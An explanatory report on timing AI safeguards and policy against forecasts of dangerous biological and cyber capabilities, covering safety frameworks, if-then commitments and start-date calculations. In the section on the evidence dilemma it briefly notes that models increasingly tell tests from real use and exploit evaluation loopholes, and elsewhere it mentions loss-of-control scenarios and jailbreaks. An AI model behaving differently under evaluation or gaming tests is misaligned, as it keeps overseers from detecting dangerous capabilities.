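# Using forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities to schedule safeguards and policy

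## Capability thresholds, crossing dates and lead times

Protections against dangerous uses of AI models take months or years to prepare. Developers and governments therefore try to predict when a model will first be able to do something dangerous, and count back from that date to decide when to start work. For example, a company may want a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Its engineers expect to need a year to collect examples, train software to recognise them, pay people to try to get round it, and connect it to every product. Its forecasters think a model that needs the filter may exist in nine months. If the engineers start today, they will finish three months after that date, and the company must either hold the model back or release it with weaker protection.

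Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun work on safeguards before their models needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic started on a stricter set of protections while its newest model did not yet need them, because it expected that models due soon might. OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected forthcoming models to reach the level it calls "High" in biology. It had already put early versions of its protections into models below that level, such as o3, and used the experience to fix faults. OpenAI gave no date, and its head of safety systems said only that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). An undated forecast like this is enough reason to start work, but a team can't tell from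 it whether it has three months or twelve.

### Thresholds and the date of crossing

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model could significantly help cause severe harm unless safeguards are in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers this risk, such as filters on users' requests and the model's answers, identity checks on users, monitoring, or protection of the model weights. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A typical threshold is OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which a model reaches when it could meaningfully help novices (people with only basic relevant training) create biological or chemical threats.

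Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise between limits on training computation and limits on risk itself. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, compares the options. A limit on training computation is easy to measure, but newer methods get more capability out of less computation, so a dangerous model may fall below it. A limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of mass casualties, is closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate that risk well for AI.

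Each developer words its own thresholds, so a crossing date (the date the first model reaches a given capability threshold) applies to only one wording. OpenAI asks how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind asks about added harm at a severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, object that published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm a crossing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a method for setting common thresholds, but for biology it still lacks key expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of making a weapon. Until those estimates are available, two agencies that quote a date for "the" biological threshold may mean different events.

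It can be hard to determine when a model crossed a capability threshold, even in retrospect. Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years of its own policy, found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available before such studies finished.

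A developer may therefore need its safeguards in place before a model crosses a threshold. When Anthropic switched on its stricter protections in May 2025, it explained that its rule covered both models that had reached a threshold and models it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Under such a rule, the protections must work by the day the company can no longer rule out a crossing. For Anthropic, that day came at least nine months before it could say whether a crossing had happened.

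### Lead times and if-then commitments

A measure's lead time is the time from the decision to prepare it until it works in practice. Its readiness date is the start date plus the lead time. The filter in the opening case has a lead time of twelve months and a readiness date one year from today. The plan fails if the crossing date comes before the readiness date.

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which safeguards it will apply at each threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set them for halting development. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define risk levels,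 including at least one that their model has not reached.

Most of these policies are based on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard if a stated capability appears. Karnofsky (2024) gives the fullest early account in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He had helped to develop the idea, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. His example is a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The condition is met if a model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If the developer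 cannot meet both requirements, it must wait. People who think the capability is imminent and people who think it will never arrive can both accept this promise, since the sceptics expect it to require little more than some testing.

If-then commitments do not, in principle, require a forecast. Mengesha and colleagues count it as a strength that they fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. But if a filter has a lead time of a year, a developer that has not planned ahead has to stop and wait for it when a test comes back positive. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, allowed for this case and named a pause as one response. Karnofsky hoped that companies would avoid the pause by using the commitment as a roadmap, so that if they expected the capability in N years, they could staff the security and filtering teams to be ready by then. OpenAI has made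 the forecast itself a trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a clause in which OpenAI requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, its highest level.

It is unclear whether a developer will stop if its safeguards are not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to publish such a framework, separated the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from a stricter list that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says this abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, argues that it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to retain promises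 that the company would not follow in practice. The change makes timing matter more, because a developer that will not wait for a late safeguard may release the model without it.

### How forecasters predict a crossing

Some forecasters extend trends in test results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even that trend. For a capability three doublings away, the February revision alone moves the expected date from 24 months away to 14. Expert surveys can miss by more. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams,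 Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool many people's probabilities on dated questions and update them as news comes in. Test scores are also only a proxy for the threshold, which concerns uplift, or how much a model raises a person's chance of success at a harmful task compared with other available tools. Trials that measure uplift directly take months, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating it for new models as a weighted sum of public benchmark scores, with weights fitted to trials of older models. Whatever the method, a planner should read the result as a probability distribution over dates. If the nine months in the opening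 case are a median, the model has an even chance of arriving sooner, and a filter finished in month twelve has at least an even chance of being late.

### Capability, wide access and harm

People who ask when AI will become dangerous may be asking when a leading developer's model will first have a dangerous capability, when many people will be able to use that capability without safeguards, or when someone will cause harm with it. These events may be years apart, and each requires different preparations.

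The crossing date sets the deadline for the developer's own measures. Security must be ready first, because someone could steal the model before its release. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gave this as a reason to assess risks before training begins as well as before release. At the High level, OpenAI's framework likewise requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A company that delays releasing a finished model by two months therefore has two more months to prepare its filters, but its security deadline stays the same.

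Wide access comes when someone publishes or steals the weights of a comparable model, or when developers with weaker safeguards catch up. As Karnofsky points out, anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. Any given capability also gets cheaper to produce over time, which brings in developers who have made no safety commitments. A filter at the leading company does not help against those other models. Most of the measures that have to work by the date of wide access are outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new pathogens early and repairing vulnerable software. OpenAI called for biological defences of this kind in 2025 because not all organisations would take the same precautions. Defenders have to build these measures during the adaptation window, the time between crossing and wide access. Any rule against publishing the weights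 of a dangerous model must also be in force before wide access, since nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.

The date of first harm depends on people as much as on models, because somebody has to want the harm, obtain the materials and succeed. Williams and colleagues surveyed experts for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent once AI matched the virologists. Even if the higher rate held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be only about 14 percent, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that models had not crossed the threshold. The risk also depends on safeguards. The experts put it at 1.25 percent a year if AI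 enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, but at 0.4 percent if AI companies also blocked jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders.

Emergency measures (outbreak investigation, treatments, and the legal power to shut a system down) have to be ready by the date of first harm. Harm comes too late to serve as the signal to begin the other work. OpenAI rejected waiting for a biological incident before deciding how much protection was enough, and Panjabi (2026), a former White House biosecurity official, calls for clear triggers that lead to action before a crisis in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*. Some warnings come before the first harm. Gounder (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models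 for research that could have supported biological weapons.

### Who plans, and what they schedule

| Planner | What it schedules | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Filters, user vetting, protection of weights, training runs and releases | Crossing date |
| Testing institutes, such as AISI | New tests, trials with human participants, examination of models before release | Well before the crossing date |
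| Legislators and regulators | Reporting duties, audits, rules on open-weight models and DNA orders | Crossing date for rules on developers, wide access for the rest |
| Public health agencies | Pathogen detection, vaccines, treatments, stockpiles | Wide access and first harm |
| Security agencies | Defence of critical computer systems, help against theft of weights, response to attacks | All three dates |

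Testing institutes also need lead time. If a trial takes longer than the interval between models, a stronger model will have replaced the tested one by the time the trial ends. Institutes therefore have to start designing the trial and recruiting participants before the model exists.

Governments have the widest range of measures to prepare and may be the furthest behind. From their list of 65 government functions, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 against scenarios of AI-related crises. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the function in time unless it had prepared beforehand. Ratings were somewhat better for biological and cyber crises than for loss of control over an AI system, because existing agencies already cover part of the work. The team produced the ratings itself, with at most two per function, and treats them as illustrative.

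The same researchers recommend that governments rely less on forecasts. They argue that because expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude, a state should build whatever helps across many scenarios. This is good advice for choosing measures, but it helps less with deciding which to start first. A ministry that can fund only five projects out of twenty still needs some view of which deadline falls first. Too short a planning horizon also does damage. The researchers note that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. An agency that planned only from that document could never start a three-year project on time.

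Some crossing dates have already passed, or planners have to act as if they had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as High in capability. Both companies acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, leading developers have since treated some cyber thresholds as reached too, and OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.5 Cyber model to security professionals. For these thresholds, the remaining work concerns wide access and harm. Higher thresholds require new preparation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a separate entry for novel biological and chemical weapons, which applies once a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of perhaps a few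 hundred specialists in the world. Anthropic recommends that at this threshold the whole industry protect its models even against well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

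## Calculating when preparation must start

To turn a forecast of the crossing date into a start date, a planner needs to know how long the measure takes to prepare and how much worse it is to finish late than to finish early. Let T be the crossing date, in months from today, and L the lead time. If work starts at date s, the readiness date is

R = s + L.

Each month that R is later than T adds a loss of cL, through delayed releases or weaker protection. Each month that R is earlier than T adds a loss of cE, because the developer has spent money and staff time sooner than it had to, or because a filter annoys legitimate users before any model needs it.

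### The start-date rule

Suppose for now that the planner knows L. Choosing a start date is then the same as choosing R, and the planner can ask whether to postpone R by one more day. If a model has already crossed the threshold by then, the extra day adds a day's share of cL. If no model has, the extra day saves a day's share of cE. Postponing therefore lowers the expected cost as long as

cE × P(T > R) > cL × P(T < R),

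where P stands for probability. As R moves later, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. Expected cost is lowest where the two are equal, and because the two probabilities add up to one, that is where

P(T < R) = cE / (cE + cL).

If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, the fraction is one half, and the planner should aim for the median crossing date. If being late is nine times as bad, the fraction is one tenth, and the measure should be ready by the 10th percentile, the date before which the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of a crossing.

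The rule comes from older work in other fields. Fosgerau and Karlström (2010), in *The value of reliability*, derive it for a traveller who must arrive by a fixed time on a road with unpredictable traffic. They show that the chance of being late that the traveller should accept depends only on the two costs. Baker and Trietsch (2024), in *Research Notes for Chapter 19*, trace the rule to the theory of how much stock a shop should hold, and say project schedulers adapted it in 1976. Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers use Mosca's inequality, a simpler comparison without probabilities. For AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that policies on dangerous capabilities assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is substantially worse than building tests too early. The rule can be used to calculate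 how much shorter the assumed timeline should be.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let T follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a median of 24 months and a sigma (the spread of its logarithm) of 0.6. Its 10th percentile is 24 × e^(−1.28 × 0.6), or about 11 months. At a cost ratio of nine, a 9-month project must start within about two months. A 15-month project should have started about four months ago. Other cost ratios give other dates:

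| Cost of a late month, in early months | Be ready by | Latest start, 9-month project | Latest start, 15-month project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 24 | Month 15 | Month 9 |
| 3 | Month 16 | Month 7 | Month 1 |
| 9 | Month 11 | Month 2 | 4 months ago |
| 19 | Month 9 | Today | 6 months ago |
| 99 | Month 6 | 3 months ago | 9 months ago |

A project that is already behind schedule is still worth starting. If the 15-month project begins today, it has a 22 percent chance of being late, and each month of delay adds about three percentage points. The planner can also pay to shorten the project.

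Planning to the 10th percentile means being early nine times out of ten and, in this example, at least 13 months early in half of all cases. Hurricane planners face a similar tradeoff. According to *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, officials who accept at most a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must also accept that at least 76 percent of evacuations will be false alarms. An evacuation is wasted if the storm turns away, but a filter finished a year early can still be used when a model requires safeguards, provided that engineers keep it up to date.

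### When the lead time is uncertain

Few teams know L in advance, but a planner can still use the rule by applying it to the chance that s + L exceeds T. In another invented example, suppose T and L are independent and normally distributed, T with a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of 10, and L with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. If work starts now, it finishes on average 12 months before the crossing, and the gap has a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), or 10.8 months. The chance of being late is about 13 percent. If work starts in six months, the chance is about 29 percent.

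To keep the chance at 10 percent, this team would have had to start nearly two months ago. If it had known that the project would take exactly 12 months, it would have had to start a little under one month ago, so not knowing L moves the required start about a month earlier.

Overruns increase the risk of being late because they raise the average length of a project as well as widening the spread. Builders began the Finnish nuclear reactor Olkiluoto 3 in 2005, expected to finish it in 2009 and completed it in 2022 (Jeon and Nishihara, 2025, *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*). Suppose that the 12-month project in the illustration really takes 18 months on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The chance of being late is then 30 percent if it starts today and 50 percent if it starts in six months, so the delay adds 20 percentage points to the risk instead of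 16.

Tasks in the same project also tend to overrun together. Baker and Trietsch warn that task durations are unlikely to be independent. A team that took twice as long as planned to collect training examples should therefore expect the later steps to run over too, and should revise L as well as T.

### Waiting for a better forecast

Unlike Fosgerau and Karlström's traveller, who learns nothing by waiting, a planner who waits will see new models, new test results and revised forecasts, and may find that the work can start later or isn't necessary. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open option value, and study it in the theory of real options. It can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel find that when an investment can't be undone, it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

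Damage that cannot be undone, by contrast, is a reason to act sooner. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through a pollution policy that costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. The government can adopt the policy now, or wait ten years to find out how harmful the pollution is. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion but allows an expected $1.24 billion in damage, so it is slightly better than adopting now. If the pollution clears at 1 percent a year instead of 2, the expected damage from waiting rises to $1.49 billion, and the government should act now.

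Pindyck's policy works from the day the government adopts it, but a safeguard with a long lead time takes effect later, so bad news about the crossing date may come too late to act on. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds a related effect in business investment. Uncertainty discourages investment when the time lag is short, but some uncertainty can encourage investment when the lag is long enough.

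Whether to wait for better information before starting a project depends on how long the project takes. Suppose a trial will report in three months and reveal whether the crossing comes at month 12 or month 36, which are equally likely today. The penalty is 1 unit for each month a project finishes early and 9 for each month it finishes late. With a 9-month project, the team is better off waiting, because it can then finish exactly on time in either case, whereas starting now would make it 15 months early on average. With a 15-month project, the team is better off starting now. The average penalty is 24 units, compared with 27 for waiting, because waiting would make the team six months late instead of three if the crossing comes at month 12.

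### Doing the slow, cheap steps first

The 15-month team can do better than either of these plans by committing to only part of the project now. Many safeguards begin with steps that take a long time but cost little, such as hiring, collecting examples, negotiating contracts and designing trials. The large costs come later, when the developer buys hardware, runs a filter on every request or restricts who may use the model. Suppose the first nine months of the project consist of low-cost steps, and holding the finished work in reserve costs only 0.2 units a month. The team starts these steps today and decides about the remaining six months when it reaches them.

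| Plan for the 15-month project | Cost if crossing is at month 12 | Cost if crossing is at month 36 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to everything now | 27 | 21 | 24 |
| Wait three months for the trial | 54 | 0 | 27 |
| Start the cheap steps now, decide on the rest later | 27 | 4.2 | 15.6 |

Even a team that knew the crossing date today would incur average costs of 13.5 units, because it could not finish by month 12. Staging the work therefore achieves about 80 percent of the savings that perfect foresight would offer over committing now. That percentage depends on the invented costs, and staging saves much less when the expensive steps are also the slow ones, as they may be for a secure data centre.

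*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about when companies should adopt AI. Tewari, an investor, compares full deployment, a small pilot and waiting. Greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of both the pilot and waiting, but the pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Similarly, early work on a safeguard is worth doing if it shortens the time needed to finish it once the team decides to go ahead. Nine months of committee meetings, for example, are not worthwhile if the remaining work will take just as long.

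A shorter remaining lead time also lets the planner decide later, with a better forecast. For storms, *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) estimates that where officials need 48 to 72 hours to prepare, each six-hour cut in that time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10 percent.

Storm forecasts improve as landfall approaches, and *A dynamic decision model applied to hurricane landfall* accounts for that improvement in a sequence of decisions. AI forecasts may not improve so reliably. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that another year of data should narrow its uncertainty on average but could easily widen it, especially if the expected date moves further away. A planner learns very little from the passage of time alone. In the lognormal example, if six months pass without a crossing or other news, the 10th percentile moves from 11.1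 to 11.5 months after the original date, so the planner has used six months and gained less than two weeks.

Some work may also be easier to do later because safety research could become more productive as models improve, a possibility Gan (2026) allows for in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. But waiting leaves the earlier models unprotected, and later work cannot undo harm they have already caused. The possible gain in productivity is therefore a reason to postpone research on problems that only stronger models have, but not to postpone protections that current models need.

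### How often to revise the date

The AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter in 2026, and its updates show both the value and the limits of a fixed schedule. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters moved their median dates for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers, one from late 2029 to mid 2028 and the other from early 2032 to mid 2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts little and felt somewhat more confident in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical pace (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027,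 whereas the most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

A planner needs to check the forecast before each decision it could change, so the interval between reviews should be shorter than the time left before the next start date. The 9-month project in the lognormal example must start within two months, so a quarterly review could miss that date. A team with a year left before its start date can review every quarter. Either team should also hold an extra review when something happens that it had forecast to be very unlikely. Between reviews, teams gain little by stopping and restarting work every time a median moves by a few weeks.

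### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that every month of lateness does equal harm. But much of the damage may come at once, for example if a developer releases a model without protection and someone copies dangerous instructions that nobody can take back. Adding a fixed penalty for any lateness moves the readiness date earlier. In the lognormal example with a cost ratio of nine, a penalty equivalent to 25 months of being early moves it from month 11 to month 9. Harm can also level off, because each further month without a filter at the leading company does less additional damage once a comparable open-weight model is available.

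**Irreversible catastrophe.** If being late could cause a catastrophe with no recovery, no finite value of cL makes sense. As cL grows, the rule approaches "be ready before any conceivable crossing", which doesn't help a planner who can't fund every project. The usual alternative is to set an acceptable level of risk and work backwards from it. Gan does this for an irreversible loss of control over AI, capping the monthly risk at close to 1 percent and the delay to development at 12 months beyond its full-speed schedule. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurements. In it, safety research must cut the final model's risk by a factor of about 57, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to the task. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so 30 months are available. The company can stay within both limits only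 if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, and perhaps not even then, because developing the model also requires computing power. The developer partly controls the crossing date in this case, since it can slow down until the safeguard is ready.

A readiness date set at a forecast's 10th percentile is only as reliable as the forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected less progress than occurred. If the true sigma in the lognormal example is 0.9 instead of 0.6, a team that is ready at month 11 has a 20 percent chance of being late, not the 10 percent it believes. The correct readiness date would be between month 7 and month 8, which even a 9-month project starting today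 would miss. A planner can guard against this by widening the published distribution before choosing a date, and by checking that the plan would still be tolerable if the median moved a year earlier.

**Correlated crossing dates and lead times**  The 13 percent chance of being late in the earlier example was calculated by treating the crossing date T and the lead time L as independent. But AI can speed up work on safeguards as well as on models. If fast progress also shortens the lead time, with a correlation of 0.5 between T and L, the chance of being late falls to about 8 percent. If fast progress lengthens the lead time, because stronger models require stronger safeguards, a correlation of −0.5 raises the chance to about 17 percent.

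When preparation must start depends heavily on which steps AI can speed up. In a hypothetical case, a forecaster assumes the historical pace of progress and expects AI to cross a dangerous capability threshold in 24 months. If progress is 1.7 times as fast, the crossing comes in about 14 months. Suppose the safeguard would have taken 12 months: four of programming, which AI speeds up by the same factor, and eight of trials, approvals and procurement, which it does not speed up. The safeguard now takes a little over 10 months, so the slack shrinks from 12 months to under 4. Slow steps like these make up a larger share of the work for laws and laboratory trials than for software filters, so the start dates for laws and trials should move earlier by the most when AI progress accelerates.

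A model may already have crossed the threshold without anyone noticing, as Williams and colleagues found for the virology test. A forecast that covers only future dates omits this possibility, so the planner should add its probability to the forecast. At a cost ratio of nine, once that probability exceeds 10 percent, the recommended readiness date has already passed, however short the project. The planner should then start as many projects as the budget allows, beginning with those that prevent the most harm for each month saved. If a developer instead spends three months confirming a crossing before it begins a nine-month project, it must keep the model off the market for a year or leave it without the safeguard for that long.

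## What acting too early and too late costs

The best start date depends on how much worse it is to act a month late than a month early, and that ratio is hard to measure. A restriction that comes too soon burdens researchers, small firms and ordinary users, who are usually not the people harmed by an attack when a restriction comes too late. The ratio also depends on the safeguard or policy. A hospital that patches its servers six months before attackers get better tools loses very little, but a government that bans open-weight models six months before the ban is needed may stop a good deal of useful work.

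### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily correct later, rather than always to act early.

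The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Some of the evidence about AI may get worse with time, whereas Collingridge assumed that waiting at least brings knowledge. According to the same review, models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. A government that waits two years may therefore have better records of past incidents but less reliable tests of the newest models.

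### Rules based on a poor proxy

California's SB 1047 is an example of a rule that could be criticized as too early. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it covered models that took at least 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train, and some modified versions of those models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

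In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that cost and computation are poor measures of danger. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. It would also apply strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how capabilities were developing, and warned that the bill might hold back useful innovation.

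The objection to computation limits has grown stronger since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, because by early 2026 improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after a model's initial training. But if small models can be dangerous too, a legislature could extend the bill instead of dropping it. Newsom also suggested looking at how people use a model. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replies that this would let developers build unsafe systems and then rely on restrictions that nobody can enforce on the users, let alone on the systems themselves.

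The two sides disagreed less about timing than the veto suggests. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in question, and that large models could make it easier. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He mainly objected that the bill was the wrong way to act.

The choice of proxy also determines who pays. A $1 million audit adds 1 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but 20 percent to that of a $5 million one, so a rule that covers everyone favours large firms. SB 1047 spared small developers by setting a high threshold, but this also left out small models that might be dangerous. A rule based directly on capability would fit the danger better, but small developers would have to pay for tests to find out whether it applied to them.

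Early rules can also lock in categories that soon stop making sense. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of a law that labels all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk", even though the same field may use AI both to make decisions about people's lives and to read scanned forms. They don't oppose regulation in general, and point out that a US law passed in 2000 helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures valid.

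### Extraordinary state powers

Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about governments that try to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it responds to harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. Such measures need stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive one would also reduce the risk.

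Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, but it was partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Its core techniques are well known, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would therefore have to add more and more controls, first on open-weight models, then on access to models that companies host, and perhaps on where researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to state in advance where they would stop.

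Encryption is a strong historical example of restricting a technology too early. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that every product include a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later executive decisions removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. When officials first considered the restrictions, they could not have accounted for all the uses that people had yet to invent.

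Restrictions can also block legitimate research. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws faster than any human. Defenders adopted them and had an advantage over attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. A government ban meant to stop criminals would have taken the tools away from law-abiding defenders. Similarly, limiting who may build advanced models means fewer outside researchers can study them closely. It also makes more products depend on the same few models, so one flaw can affect all those products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

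These examples don't show that early intervention usually fails. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage when the internet was new, that teenagers brought down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They also consider some early measures mild, such as voluntary testing before a model's release, which could give defenders time to prepare. Their argument is strongest against restrictions that work only if they are permanent and cover everyone, and much weaker against a delay of a few months with a fixed end.

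### False alarms and GPT-2

A warning that seems to come to nothing can make people less willing to believe the next one. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published their own copy in August. Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

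OpenAI correctly anticipated the kind of misuse, but its warning about GPT-2 came years early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents people using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but the systems they use are far more capable than GPT-2. The warning did little direct harm, since it limited access to one model for nine months. The damage to credibility is harder to estimate, though critics have brought up GPT-2 when developers held back later models. OpenAI had described the staged release as an experiment, partly to prepare for stronger models. It may have been worthwhile for that purpose, but most of the public heard only that the model was too dangerous to release.

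### The attacks of autumn 2026

The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026 is the best recent evidence on the harm from acting too late. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but in late September nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

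Two months later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software built to test an organisation's own defences, and ran it on cheap open models or through access bought from illegal resellers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the FBI had warned about Artex, the most prominent of these tools, which both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using.

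Japan has published the most detailed figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists 166 reports of personal data exposed through unauthorised access in April, 303 in September, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 reports in September to 52 in October. Incidents since April had affected a cumulative 260 million people, a total about twice Japan's population because many people were victims more than once. The whole previous fiscal year had 1,256 reports, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

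These figures don't measure how much harm AI caused. The Commission doesn't mention AI in its tables, and it is *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, that says AI tools powered many of the attacks. Double reporting may inflate the count, since a company and its contractor can both report the same incident, but leaving out banks and telecommunications firms lowers it. Still, a fivefold rise within weeks left little time to prepare, and nobody can take back personal data that criminals have already copied. At the end of October the Japanese government promised to draw up emergency countermeasures quickly. Officials who write rules under such pressure have less time to consult experts or test whether the rules work.

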